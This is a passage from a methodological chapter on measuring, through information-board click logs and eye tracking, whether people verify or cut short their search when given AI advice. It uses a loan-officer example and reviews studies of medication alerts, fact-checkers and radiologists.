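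The purpose of a study can also justify using an information board. *(Re)Visiting the Decision Factory*, a handbook chapter about MouselabWEB, names two advantages of process data: researchers can test several theories against each other, and they can see how individuals differ. Neither use requires people to behave on the board exactly as they would elsewhere. If two theories predict different openings on the same board, the log can be evidence against one of them even though the board slows everybody down. This is a good defence of the research psychologists invented the method for, but it works less well for AI advice, where researchers often want to know how much people search.

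### Covers and the price of checking

Covers probably discourage searching more among officers with advice, who can follow it instead. This would distort the bank's comparison of officers with and without advice. In the earlier example, officers earn 10 cents for each right choice. If the AI is right on 80% of boards, an officer who follows its advice earns 8 cents per board on average, so checking can add at most 2 cents. An officer without advice who picks one of the three applicants at random earns 3.3 cents on average, so searching can add up to 6.7 cents.

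If officers value their time at 0.4 cents a second ($14.40 an hour) and take 4 seconds to read an open table, reading it costs 1.6 cents, and both officers do it. If covers stretch the reading to 10 seconds, it costs 4 cents. The officer without advice still searches, because the search is worth 6.7 cents to them. The officer with advice stops, because it is worth only 2 cents to them. The bank would find strong search truncation on its board, although the same officers would have read the whole table if it had been open. Real officers don't calculate like this, but they do respond to effort, so a board can create the effect it was built to detect.

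A board can also lead people to check more than they would at work. Twelve covered boxes in a neat grid look as if they matter, and opening them all takes a few seconds. At work, B's employment record might be a scanned document in a separate system behind a login. Consistent with this, Lohse and Johnson found that people search more systematically with Mouselab, and in the experiment on evidence for and against an option, most participants opened everything in every round. Officers who would never look for the record at work may open it on the board because it is there, and the bank would then underestimate how often they accept advice without checking it.

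Which error is larger depends on how the effort of opening a cell compares with the effort of checking at work, and the bank can measure both. It can time officers looking up an employment record in the real system and set a matching delay on the board's cells, such as a long one if the lookup takes 20 seconds. No delay would be needed if the record is one click away.

The bank can also add two groups of officers who see the same table without covers, one with the recommendation and one without. These groups produce no log, but the bank can still compare their choices with those made on covered boards. If officers accept wrong recommendations on 30% of open boards and 50% of covered ones, the covers are probably discouraging them from checking. If the rates are about equal, the bank has more reason to trust its log. The group without the recommendation shows whether officers can find the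 right applicant from the table alone.

### Boards that carry a recommendation

The spacecraft experiments come close to putting AI advice on an information board, because the readings were hidden and an aid proposed diagnoses. The main difference is that students looked up readings on a simulated control panel instead of in a table of options and attributes. Schrah, Dalal and Sniezek's study of advice and information search is similar.

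Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, also uses a method similar to the information board. Willemsen told the seminar that he and his colleagues had shown people lists of recommended films by title only. Hovering over a title revealed the poster and further details, so the log showed how many of the suggestions each person inspected. It also showed how much effort they spent, which their final choice alone would not have revealed. People spent more effort on a list of 20 films than on a list of five. They also found it harder to choose from the longer list and were less satisfied.

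In film recommendations, the hidden details help people decide what they would enjoy, but unlike on the loan board, no cell proves that the algorithm was wrong. The film log can therefore measure search depth, but not whether people caught an error. To test checking, the researcher has to add a fact that should rule a film out. For example, participants might have to choose a film suitable for a six-year-old, and the age rating of one highly recommended film might appear only on hovering.

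Another study by the same group asked why people ignore some recommendations. Some reasons were good grounds for never suggesting the item again, while others meant it was worth showing again. The log of an information board doesn't record why someone left an item closed either. An officer may leave B's employment record closed because the AI seems reliable, because the other three columns already look convincing, or because it is late in the afternoon, and the log would look the same in each case.

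## Turning a click log into measures of checking

Before calculating anything from a board's log, researchers usually combine each opening of a cell and its closing into one line per acquisition.

Suppose Dana works on the loan board, where the AI wrongly recommends applicant B and B's employment record is the decisive item. On this board a cell opens once the pointer has rested on it for a tenth of a second. Her table looks like this, with times in milliseconds since the board appeared:

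| Person | Board | Item | Opened | Closed | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | B, income | 1,100 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Dana | 1 | B, debt | 2,140 | 3,340 | Yes |
| Dana | 1 | B, payment history | 3,480 | 3,630 | Yes |
| Dana | 1 | A, income | 4,200 | 5,300 | Yes |

At 6,500 ms she accepts B.

The bank also needs a second table with one line for each officer on each board. It holds the officer's choice, when the officer made it and when the recommendation appeared. An officer who accepts the advice without opening anything has no lines in the first table, so averages from that table alone would leave out the officers who checked least.

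### Page and click logs in the same format

With ordinary software, the researcher has to build the same table from the log. *SearchLog*, the browser extension for laboratory studies, saves separate events, each with a session number, a time in milliseconds and a type, such as a search, a mouse movement or a change of tab. The researcher finds each opening by pairing the time a page comes to the front with the time it goes away.

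Suppose Luis is reading a loan summary and opens the credit record in a background tab at second 10. He switches to that tab at second 24 and returns to the summary at second 31, so the dwell time is 7 seconds. Counting from when the page loaded would give 21 seconds. If Luis moved to his email at second 28, the dwell time should end there, but the researcher will know this only if the log records when the browser window loses focus.

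The researcher also has to decide what counts as one item. A three-page credit record is one item if the bank wants to know whether Luis consulted it, but three if the default appears only on the last page. On the open web, nobody knows how many items were available, so the researcher can't calculate search depth as a share of them. *SearchLog* partly solves this problem by storing the ranked list of search results, which lets the researcher calculate the share that the person opened. It also stores any AI summary at the top of the list, which people can read without opening anything.

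Some logged events don't belong to any item. In *Guidance Source Matters* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025), 87 people chose which of 33 attributes in an unfamiliar customer dataset to use in a business report. Most could ask for up to ten suggestions, while a control group got none. The software logged 18 kinds of events. Inspecting an attribute's description or clicking it to see its records concerns one attribute, so each can become a line in the table, but turning a page of the data table or switching tabs can't. The description is much shorter than the records, so it makes sense to add a column for the type of event and not treat the two as the same amount of checking.

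### Cleaning the log

Dana's 150 milliseconds on B's payment history were probably an accident. Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, describe deleting openings shorter than 200 milliseconds as standard practice in MouselabWEB studies, because people are unlikely to process them consciously. In their study, Americans made 30 choices between options that differed in the participant's own bonus and in real carbon emissions, with all the figures under covers. MouselabWEB's *Datalyser* can delete openings shorter than a threshold the researcher sets, then calculate the time and number of openings for each box.

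No threshold perfectly separates reading from accidental openings. Openings in Payne and colleagues' timed choices averaged about half a second, so a threshold that long would have deleted many openings in which people were reading. A threshold of 50 milliseconds would have kept the two 60-millisecond openings that Luis made while crossing the board. The bank can calculate its main results with thresholds of 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds and report whether the conclusion changes.

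Deleting an opening can create a false repeat. Suppose Luis reads B's debt for 800 milliseconds, slips onto the next cell for 60 and returns for 700. Once the slip is deleted, the log shows two openings of B's debt in a row, as if he had checked it twice. The bank should merge them into one acquisition of 1,500 milliseconds if the gap between them is short, for example under 300 milliseconds. If Luis read another cell in between, the second opening is a real return and should stay.

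Idle time is harder to recognise. An officer who answers the phone for a minute with the pointer resting on a cell will appear to have studied that cell for a minute. One common rule flags any value more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, but long interruptions inflate the standard deviation, so the rule can miss some of them. If an officer's total dwell times on ten boards are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 60 and 90 seconds, the mean is 18.5 seconds and the standard deviation 30.6. The limit is then 78.5 seconds, and the 60-second board is not flagged. A version based on the median and the typical distance from it puts the limit at about 8 seconds and flags both long times. Wyss and colleagues applied five rules of this kind and flagged a choice when at least three agreed.

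They removed choices with unusually short viewing times as well as long ones, since a short time may mean that the person wasn't engaged. In a study of AI advice, a short time may be the effect the researchers are looking for, so the bank should flag only the long times. On flagged boards, it can still keep the record of which cells the officer opened and discard only the dwell times.

A click log can also have missing records. If Dana accepts B with a key press while a cell is still open, that opening has no closing time. In such cases, *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of unprompted AI help, ended any ongoing hover when the trial ended. If the first table has no lines for a board but the second contains Dana's choice, she most likely opened nothing, and her search depth is zero. If the second table has no line either, the software probably failed and the value is missing.

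That distinction can change a study's results. Wyss and colleagues excluded 52 people with more than five missing choices, and 408 of 1,999 people for opening no box in more than five choices. These and the other criteria left 1,451 people. The exclusions were reasonable because nobody in the experiment received a recommendation, so a person who opened nothing was guessing. The main conclusions also held in the full sample.

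Opening no cells is a strategy when people have AI advice. Suppose 100 officers get advice, and 20 of them open nothing while the other 80 open nine cells on average. Officers in a control group open ten. The mean with advice is 7.2 cells, 28% fewer than in the control group. If the bank excludes the 20 as inattentive, the mean rises to 9 and the difference shrinks to 10%. The bank can instead screen out careless participants with a test before the advice, such as a comprehension question or a practice board.

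### Depth, dwell and focus

The table shows eight measures for Dana's board, first with all four openings and then without the 150-millisecond one.

| Measure | Formula | All openings | 200 ms minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search depth | Different cells opened / cells available | 4/12 = 33% | 3/12 = 25% |
| Decisive item | 1 if opened, 0 if not | 0 | 0 |
| Total dwell time | Sum of (closed − opened) | 3,350 ms | 3,200 ms |
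| B's share of dwell time | Dwell time on B / total dwell time | 2,250/3,350 = 67% | 2,100/3,200 = 66% |
| Re-openings | Openings − different cells opened | 0 | 0 |
| B's share of openings | Openings of B's cells / all openings | 3/4 = 75% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Payne's index | Explained below | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected index (SM) | Explained below | 1.58 | 0.92 |

Search truncation compares depth with the no-advice control:

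truncation = 1 − (cells opened with advice / mean cells opened in the control group)

If the control group opens 10 cells on average, Dana's search is 1 − 4/10 = 60% shorter than that average before filtering and 1 − 3/10 = 70% shorter after it. The bank has to filter the control group's log too. If that lowered the control mean from 10 to 9 cells, the 70% would become 1 − 3/9 = 67%. Statistical tests are needed to tell whether the groups differ by more than chance.

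Total dwell time counts only the time when a cell was open. Dana spent 6,500 milliseconds on the board and had a cell open for 3,350 of them. The log doesn't show whether she was thinking or distracted during the other 3,150. Time on the whole board is therefore easier to record than dwell time, but it is a poorer measure of reading.

For the balance of attention, Wyss and colleagues used a measure that runs from −1 to +1. They subtracted the time people spent on bonus figures from the time they spent on carbon figures and divided by the total. The bank can do the same for B against the other two applicants:

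(2,250 − 1,100) / 3,350 = 0.34

This is B's share of dwell time on a different scale, since 2 × 0.67 − 1 is also 0.34. In the carbon study, Democrats scored 0.08 higher than Republicans, so by the same conversion they gave about four percentage points more of their viewing time to the carbon figures.

B's share of openings needs to be compared with its share in the control group, because B has the best income, debt and payment history, and officers without advice may also look at B more. An officer who opens all twelve cells once gives B a share of 4/12, or 33%, but a higher share doesn't by itself show that the recommendation attracted attention. The share is also erratic when officers open few cells, since an officer who opens only one can only score 0% or 100%.

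Some researchers measure how unevenly people spread their search, for example by calculating the standard deviation of the share of cells a person opened for each option. Dana opened 1/4 of A's cells, 3/4 of B's and none of C's, which gives 0.31. Narechania and colleagues used a related quantity, the variance in the number of interactions across all the attributes, as a measure of uncertainty, reasoning that people keep returning to items they can't decide about. On the loan board, an officer who opens every cell once has a variance of 0, and so does an officer who opens none. Such measures need to be read alongside search depth to tell these officers apart.

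### Before and after the advice

When the recommendation is visible from the start, as it was for Dana, all openings come after it. If it appears partway through, the bank can count the openings before and after it. Suppose Dana's had appeared at 3,000 milliseconds. She opened B's income before it and B's payment history and A's income after it, but she had B's debt open when it appeared. The simplest rule is to count an opening in the period in which it began. For dwell times, splitting the opening is more accurate, with 860 milliseconds before the recommendation and 340 after.

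To measure verification, Narechania and colleagues subtracted the number of interactions with each suggested attribute before the suggestion from the number after it, then added up the differences. The median total was 31 when people believed the suggestions came from an AI, 14 for a human expert and 12.5 for a group of analysts. Only the difference between the AI and the group was statistically significant. The researchers also measured the suggested attributes' share of all interactions, which was again highest for the AI.

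People may well have checked the AI more. However, selecting an attribute for the report counts as an interaction with it, so people who adopted a suggestion without checking it also raised their score. The timing of requests also affects the score. Someone who asks for a suggestion in the first minute has had almost no time to interact with that attribute before the request and has the rest of the session to do so afterwards. The bank can avoid the first problem by counting only openings that display information. It can address the second by dividing the counts before and after the request by the length of each period, or by showing the advice to everyone at the same moment.

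### The order of search

Each pair of consecutive openings is a move. A move from B's income to B's debt stays within one option, while a move from B's income to A's income stays within one attribute. The usual summary is an index from Payne's work in the 1970s:

Payne's index = (within-option moves − within-attribute moves) / (within-option moves + within-attribute moves)

The index runs from −1, for someone who compares applicants one attribute at a time, to +1, for someone who reads one applicant at a time. Dana made two within-option moves among B's cells. Her next move, from B's payment history to A's income, changed both the applicant and the attribute, so it does not count toward the index. Her index is therefore (2 − 0)/(2 + 0) = 1. Without the 150-millisecond opening, she has one within-option move and one move that does not count, and her index is still 1. The index is undefined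 for an officer who makes no within-option or within-attribute moves, which includes anyone who opens fewer than two cells.

A score of 1 is weak evidence here that an officer read the board systematically. From any cell on the loan board, an officer can move to 11 others, of which three belong to the same applicant, two to the same attribute, and six to neither. Someone who opened cells at random would therefore have an expected index of about (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2, because the board has more attributes than applicants. The figure would be 0.5 on a board with two options and four attributes, and 0 on a board with equal numbers of each. Short searches weaken the evidence further, since a person who makes three random moves on the loan board scores 1 about 39% of the time.

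Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, examined how the index behaves when people select information at random, and concluded that it can mislead researchers about a person's strategy. They derived an alternative, which later papers call SM, for "search measure". With K options, M attributes, N moves in total, *o* within-option moves and *a* within-attribute moves, the formula is:

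SM = √N × [(K × M / N) × (o − a) − (M − K)] / √[K² × (M − 1) + M² × (K − 1)]

The term M − K removes the advantage that the board's shape gives to one direction. The denominator puts the result in standard deviations, so SM measures how far the balance of moves lies from what random opening would produce. A value of around 2 or more would be unusual for someone opening cells at random. A positive value means mostly within-option search, and a negative value means mostly within-attribute search.

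For Dana's three moves on the loan board:

SM = √3 × [(12/3) × 2 − 1] / √(27 + 32) = 1.73 × 7 / 7.68 = 1.58

So her search leans towards reading one applicant at a time, but chance could plausibly explain this. After the filter she has two moves, only one of them within an option, and SM falls to 0.92.

The zero point is not quite exact, because it assumes random opening in which the next cell may be the same one again, and in most logs people always move to a different cell. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, calculated that random search gives an SM of 0.54 on their board of two gambles with four pieces of information each, a figure that corresponds to 100 moves. On the loan board, 100 random moves would give about 0.12, which is small enough to ignore.

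SM grows with the number of moves, which is a more serious problem for research on advice. If Dana had made three times as many moves in the same proportions, Payne's index would still be 1, but SM would rise from 1.58 to 2.73. Advice that shortened the search without changing its style would therefore lower SM. The bank would need to report the number of moves alongside SM, or compare officers who made similar numbers of moves.

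Order also depends on how the board looks. When Pachur and colleagues calculated SM from another team's data on choices between gambles, they got 5.1 and 4.5 for two types of problem, compared with 0.87 and 0.31 in their own experiment. They suspect the difference arose because the other team had drawn a line between the two gambles. SM is safest for comparing groups that used the same board, where it can detect real shifts. *Time pressure effects on decision-making in intertemporal loss scenarios* applied the formula to eye movements between two options with two attributes each, where M − K is zero. The mean SM was 0.29 without time pressure and below zero with it, so people in a hurry more often compared the options on a single attribute.

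### Which measures come closest to verification

Most of the measures above can rise even when officers put no more effort into checking the advice. The strongest single sign that an officer tested the advice is that they opened B's employment record. The bank can tighten this measure by counting only openings long enough to read the record, using the control group to set the minimum time. If officers without advice who kept the record open for less than 600 milliseconds chose B as often as those who never opened it, openings that short shouldn't count.

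Officers can also open the decisive item by chance. An officer who opens four of the twelve cells at random has a 4/12 chance of opening it, which is the same as the search depth. The bank can therefore use search depth as a baseline, but only if layouts rotate. If officers with advice open 33% of the cells on average and 33% of them open the decisive item, nothing suggests that they were looking for it. If 60% of them open it, they are choosing the cells that can expose a mistake, even though they search less than the control group.

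Openings of B's other cells after the advice are weaker evidence, because the person may be testing the recommendation or looking for reasons to agree with it. Dana's log fits both. Depth, total openings, total dwell time and time on the board measure activity. In the experiment by Narechania and colleagues, people who received suggestions without a named source made a median of 141 interactions and selected 10.5 attributes, while people without suggestions made 145.5 interactions and selected 6. The suggestions had clearly changed what people did, but the amount of activity was nearly the same.

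Re-openings may reflect how hard a figure is to remember rather than careful double-checking. Pachur and colleagues found that people opened the largest possible outcomes of gambles more often than the smallest ones, yet decision rules that gave priority to the largest outcomes predicted choices no better than chance. The number of openings depended partly on how much the two gambles' values differed. People looked up values more often when the difference was larger, perhaps because two similar figures are easy to store as one. On the loan board, A's debt is twice B's, while their incomes differ by only about a sixth, so officers may return to the debt column more often than to the income column whether or not they doubt the AI.

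Long dwell times have the same ambiguity. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* counted cursor pauses of more than half a second and interpreted them as either hesitation or focused inspection. An officer who lingers on B's income may be weighing it against the recommendation or just reading slowly.

Some researchers use language models to infer people's thoughts from the logs. In *Beyond the Click*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026) had three AI agents label each action in 50,000 sessions of web searching, technical questions and film ratings with one of six states, such as following a promising lead or giving up on one. The labels matched those of three doctoral students in 92.4% of cases. But the students also inferred the states from the logs, so the agreement doesn't show that either they or the AI knew what users were thinking. On the film ratings, adding the labels improved predictions by up to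 6.6% over behaviour alone, but by only 1.8% over shuffled labels. For a bank that can decide where to put the decisive item, recording whether officers open it is simpler and easier to defend.

### Why a single score misleads

With eight or more measures to report, researchers may want to add them up into one "checking score". Suppose the bank averages search depth, whether the officer opened the decisive item, and dwell time as a share of the control group's mean, which is 10 seconds. Ines opens every cell except B's employment record and spends 8 seconds reading. Omar opens only B's four cells and spends 3.8 seconds:

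| | Depth | Decisive item | Dwell time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.92 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Omar | 0.33 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Ines and Omar both score 0.57, although Omar saw that B's contract ends next month and Ines has no reason to doubt the AI. If advice led officers who search like Ines to search like Omar instead, the average would stay at 0.57 and the bank would conclude that advice had no effect on checking, even though the officers were opening far fewer cells and catching more errors. The scores also depend on the weights. Without dwell time, Ines scores 0.46 and Omar 0.67, and the log can't settle which weights are right.

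Adding measures makes sense when each imperfectly measures the same quantity, as the questions in an arithmetic test do, but search measures often reflect different things. In the experiments by Pachur and colleagues, the direction of search varied with the difficulty of the choice, while the frequency of openings varied with how similar the values were. Before combining measures, the bank can at least check whether officers who score high on one also score high on the others.

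A safer plan is to name one main measure before collecting the data, usually whether the officer opened the decisive item, and to report the others separately. Choosing the measure afterwards makes false findings more likely. If advice had no effect and the bank tested eight independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%. The bank's eight measures overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

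## Testing whether advice cuts the search short

Suppose the bank's main measure is whether officers open B's employment record, and 40% of the officers with advice do so. That figure alone doesn't show whether advice cut the search short, because some officers would have left the record closed anyway. The bank needs to compare how much an officer searches with advice with how much the same officer would have searched on the same board without it. Nobody can observe both, because Dana can see a board for the first time only once. Every test for search truncation therefore needs a substitute for the search that wasn't observed.

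### Designs that supply the comparison

The bank can randomly assign officers to get the recommendation or to work without it as a control group. The two groups differ only by chance before the advice is given, so the control group shows roughly what the other officers would have done without advice. If 65% of the control group open the record, the advice lowered checking by about 25 percentage points. This net change could mean that 25 officers in every hundred stopped checking, or that 35 stopped and 10 started, perhaps because the recommendation made them curious about B.

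If the same 100 officers work on one board with advice and one without, the bank can see both kinds of change:

| | Opened the record with advice | Left it closed with advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Opened it without advice** | 30 | 35 |
| **Left it closed without advice** | 10 | 25 |

The opening rates are again 65% and 40%. The 55 officers who did the same thing both times give no information about the effect of advice. Some of the other 45 would have changed anyway, since people don't search identically twice, but chance should produce about as many changes in each direction. McNemar's test compares the two numbers:

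(35 − 10)² / (35 + 10) = 13.9

Chance alone would push this above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the bank can conclude that advice reduced checking.

An officer who gets the same board twice may remember that B's contract ends next month. Researchers can leave several weeks between the sessions, or use different boards and decide at random which ones carry advice, so that the harder boards don't all end up in one condition. Comparing this year's logs with those from before the bank bought its AI takes less work than either, but the applicants, the staff and the workload may all have changed since then.

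The advice should also reach everyone in the same way. In a follow-up experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* used stored answers from the model instead of querying it live when people asked for help. This removed failed queries and waiting times, either of which could change how long people search.

When the bank estimates truncation, it can include the loan boards where the AI is right. A recommendation for B looks the same on the screen whether B's job is permanent or about to end, so officers have no reason to search differently until they open the record. This doesn't work for systems that warn about problems, because a correct warning and a missing one look different from the start.

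### Stopping early, steering and looking for support

Advice can change a search without making it shorter. Suppose the AI's panel recommends B and lists three reasons: high income, low debt and a clean payment history. The table shows how a control group might search, and then how officers with advice might search if the panel had only one kind of effect:

| Group | Cells opened out of 12 | B's cells opened out of 4 | Share who open B's employment record |
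|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Advice, officers stop earlier | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| Advice steers officers to B | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| Advice, officers look only for support | 9 | 3 | 0% |

Officers who stop earlier open fewer cells of every kind. Officers whom the advice steers open all of B's cells and fewer of A's and C's, so the advice makes them more likely to catch the error. Officers looking for support open the three columns that the panel mentions, for all three applicants, and never open employment. Search depth is 75% in three of the four rows, but the share of officers who see the decisive item ranges from none to all. A bank that measured only depth would miss both the most helpful and the most harmful effect.

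To detect early stopping, the bank can plot the share of officers still searching after each cell opened. The plot shows whether everyone stops a little sooner or a few officers stop almost at once. To detect steering, the bank can compare which cells these officers open with which cells the control group opens.

Looking for support is the hardest to establish. People often look mainly for information that agrees with the option they already prefer, but an officer who opens only the columns that the AI mentioned may be honestly checking its reasons. The cells on the loan board also aren't labelled by which side they favour, so officers can deliberately avoid bad news about B only by guessing where it is. For a clearer test, the bank could offer eight short notes on B, four headed "reason to lend" and four headed "reason not to lend", so that officers know which side each note supports before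 they open it. If officers with advice open mostly the favourable notes, and officers without advice open both kinds equally, the advice has made the search one-sided.

### Advice that people ask for

*No decision-maker is an Island* (Schrah, Dalal and Sniezek, 2006) studied how people gathered information when they could also get advice from an expert. Everyone chose to get the advice, but typically only after completing more than 75% of their own search. The researchers divide the search into two stages, "hypothesis generation" before the advice and "hypothesis testing" after it. People used the expert to decide more accurately rather than to save effort, and they agreed with the expert more when the task was more complex.

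Advice that arrives this late can't shorten the search much. If Dana asks the AI after opening nine of the twelve cells, it can save her at most three openings. By then she probably also has a favourite. If the AI disagrees with her, she has a specific question to settle, such as whether she overlooked something about B. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) suggest that people process others' opinions differently when they already have one of their own, and that process measures could trace the difference. An officer who sees the recommendation before opening any cells has not yet formed an opinion, and can adopt the recommendation as a starting point.

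Knowing that advice is available may also change how people search before they see it. An officer might search less and leave the work to the AI, but searching more can also be sensible. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* presents a model in which people who expect free information later have a reason to gather small amounts themselves, and an experiment that varies when the free information arrives.

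Suppose Luis thinks there is a 70% probability that refusing a loan is right. The file contains a letter that points to the right decision 60% of the time. If the letter favours approval, the probability that refusing is right falls only to 61%, so he would refuse either way and has no reason to read it. The letter becomes worth reading if he will later get a recommendation from an AI that is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the letter's. If the AI recommends approval, as it will in 42% of such cases, its advice exactly cancels his own view, and he can follow the letter. Doing so raises his accuracy in those cases from 50% to 60%, and his overall accuracy from 70% to 74.2%.

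If the AI gives its recommendation first, Luis needs the letter only in the 42% of cases where the AI disagrees with him. In the other 58%, he would refuse regardless of what the letter said. He reaches the same 74.2% while opening the letter less often, so a shorter search after early advice isn't necessarily careless.

The bank's log of the cells officers open before pressing an "ask the AI" button doesn't show how they would search without AI, because they know the button is there. The control group therefore has to work without the button. If the bank finds no truncation with the button, it can't assume the same for a system that displays its recommendation as soon as the file opens.

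### Medication alerts and the drug reference

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, went back to the logs of the simulated prescribing experiment with 120 medical students. Earlier studies of simulated process control, which they cite, had linked errors to reduced checking of automated aids, but no one had directly tested the link for medication alerts.

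Each student worked through six scenarios: a simple and a complex case with no alerts, with correct alerts and with incorrect alerts. The simple cases listed three medicines to prescribe and the complex ones eight. The decisive item was the dangerous medicine's page in the built-in drug reference. The software logged which pages students opened and for how long. The researchers left out scenarios in which students were interrupted, because the interruptions came while the students were checking.

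A correct alert appeared when the student entered the dangerous medicine. In the incorrect condition, the software gave no warning about that medicine and warned against a safe one instead. The table combines the simple and complex cases, which gives 240 scenarios per row:

| Condition | Opened the page for the dangerous medicine | Missed the danger after opening it | Missed the danger without opening it |
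|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct alerts | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Incorrect alerts | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

Incorrect alerts cut the share of students who opened the decisive page by about two thirds, from 51.7% to 17.5% in simple cases and from 42.5% to 13.3% in complex ones. Correct alerts made no significant difference.

Students with correct alerts may still have searched less thoroughly than those without. The alert named the dangerous medicine and linked directly to its page, while students without alerts had to work out which of three or eight medicines to look up. False alerts also steered students, who opened the page of the wrongly flagged medicine in 48.9% of the scenarios where the alert appeared. They looked up correctly flagged medicines at a similar rate, also a little under half the time. They had no such prompt for the dangerous medicine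 that the software missed, and many probably took the lack of an alert as a sign that it was safe.

The 15.4% therefore reflects both a shorter search and one that the false alert had directed elsewhere. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two kinds of error, because every scenario with incorrect alerts gave students the chance to make both. Adding a condition in which the software was on but never gave an alert would show how much of the fall comes from the absence of alerts alone.

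The control condition also differed from the others in more than the alerts. In the original paper, Lyell and colleagues told students when the alerts were off and advised them to use the drug reference to find errors. That reminder may have raised the 47.1%, which would account for some of the gap between it and 15.4%.

Opening the page helped, but many students still made the wrong choice. Among the students with incorrect alerts who opened the decisive page, 45.9% prescribed the dangerous medicine anyway. Of those who looked up a safe medicine after a false alert, 45.9% still withheld it, compared with 82.8% of those who didn't look it up. Both percentages happen to match those for missed dangers, because 51 of 111 is the same proportion as 17 of 37, and 96 of 116 is the same as 168 of 203.

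The table also gives a rough idea of how much harm came from students not opening the page. Overall, they missed the danger in 47.1% of scenarios without alerts and in 77.1% of those with incorrect alerts, a rise of 30 points. Suppose students had opened the page as rarely as they did with incorrect alerts, but had otherwise made errors at the rates seen without alerts:

0.154 × 35.4% + 0.846 × 57.5% = 54.1%

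The drop in openings would then account for 7 of the 30 points. Using the error rates with incorrect alerts instead gives about 12 points. Neither figure is a causal estimate, because students who opened the page may already have been more suspicious. But most of the rise seems to come from something other than the drop in openings. Without alerts, 42.5% of the students who never opened the page still avoided the danger, presumably because they recognised it or were cautious. With incorrect alerts, only 17.2% did. Students who saw incorrect alerts appear to have stopped using their own knowledge as well as the reference, but the click log recorded only the drop in use of the reference.

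Without alerts, students spent 34% of their task time reading the reference, compared with 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. The researchers analysed this only for the 466 scenarios, out of 720, in which a student opened at least one page, and they lost another 100 to a software fault and other problems. As on the loan board, leaving out the people who opened nothing can hide truncation. It can even make the search look longer with alerts, if the quickest readers are the ones who stop opening pages.

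The 18.2% for correct alerts is harder to interpret as a failure, because those students read less but also made far fewer mistakes, missing the danger in only 8.3% of scenarios. Students spent a smaller share of their time on the reference in complex cases (19.5%) than in simple ones (33.6%), but this may not mean they were less careful. Complex cases had five more prescriptions to enter, which took time away from reading.

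The students worked without time limits or competing duties, and 11 of the 120 never opened a reference page. Experienced doctors may know more of the answers and may check less on a busy ward.

### Fact-checkers and radiologists

More recent experiments use newer AI and find more varied effects on search. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether factual statements were true. In the second stage, each person assessed eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order. In one arrangement, people worked without AI help, and in another they always saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, a leading model when the study ran in 2024. The researchers recorded the time spent on each statement, whether the person clicked a link to a Google search, and whether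 the person reported using an outside source.

People put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending less time on those statements and more on the ones where it was unsure. This made their own judgement only slightly less precise. They were more accurate with the AI's estimates than without them. When the AI was confident, they would have been even more accurate if they had accepted its answer, so their main mistake in those cases was trusting their own judgement too much. The link click shows only that someone started a search, since the researchers didn't log what people read afterwards.

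In radiology, researchers track the eyes instead of the mouse, because they can't divide an X-ray into covered cells without spoiling it. Instead of search depth, they measure coverage, the share of the image that the reader's gaze passes close to. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions. Iversen (2025) reports in *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time* that the study included 12 radiologists and 150 cases, half of them with confirmed cancer.

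Radiologists' reading time barely changed, at 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it, according to a summary by the Institut national du cancer, the French cancer agency. But their gaze covered less of the breast with AI, 9.5% instead of 11.1%, and they spent longer looking at the lesion, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. The AI changed where the radiologists looked without making them stop sooner, and they detected cancer more accurately. This could do harm when the AI marks the wrong place, since radiologists look less at the rest of the image.

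Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that radiologists searched longer and more widely with advice. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, and again without them at least two weeks later. With the boxes they took 4.9 seconds longer on average and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, although their eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner. The researchers had made the boxes themselves, to match a stated accuracy of 80%, and analysed gaze only for the 96 images where the box was right. All three radiologists also saw the boxes in the first session, so some of the extra time may come from unfamiliarity with the task.

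Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used the opposite order in *Automation bias in action*. Ten breast screening readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with AI six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Their rate of fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on a point, fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the fall in detection, so the readers' decisions may have changed more than their search did. However, the fixation rate doesn't show whether they looked in the right place.

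The order of the sessions makes it harder to tell how much of this came from the AI. Of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Wrong warnings shouldn't improve accuracy, so practice or memory of the first session may have helped. The last two radiology studies could have avoided the problem by varying the order between readers.

### When stopping early is sensible

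A log that shows less search with advice doesn't show that people should have searched more. A check takes time, and it pays only if it is likely enough to prevent a mistake. A person who wants to avoid losses should check when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is right, d the chance that checking reveals an error if there is one, L the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

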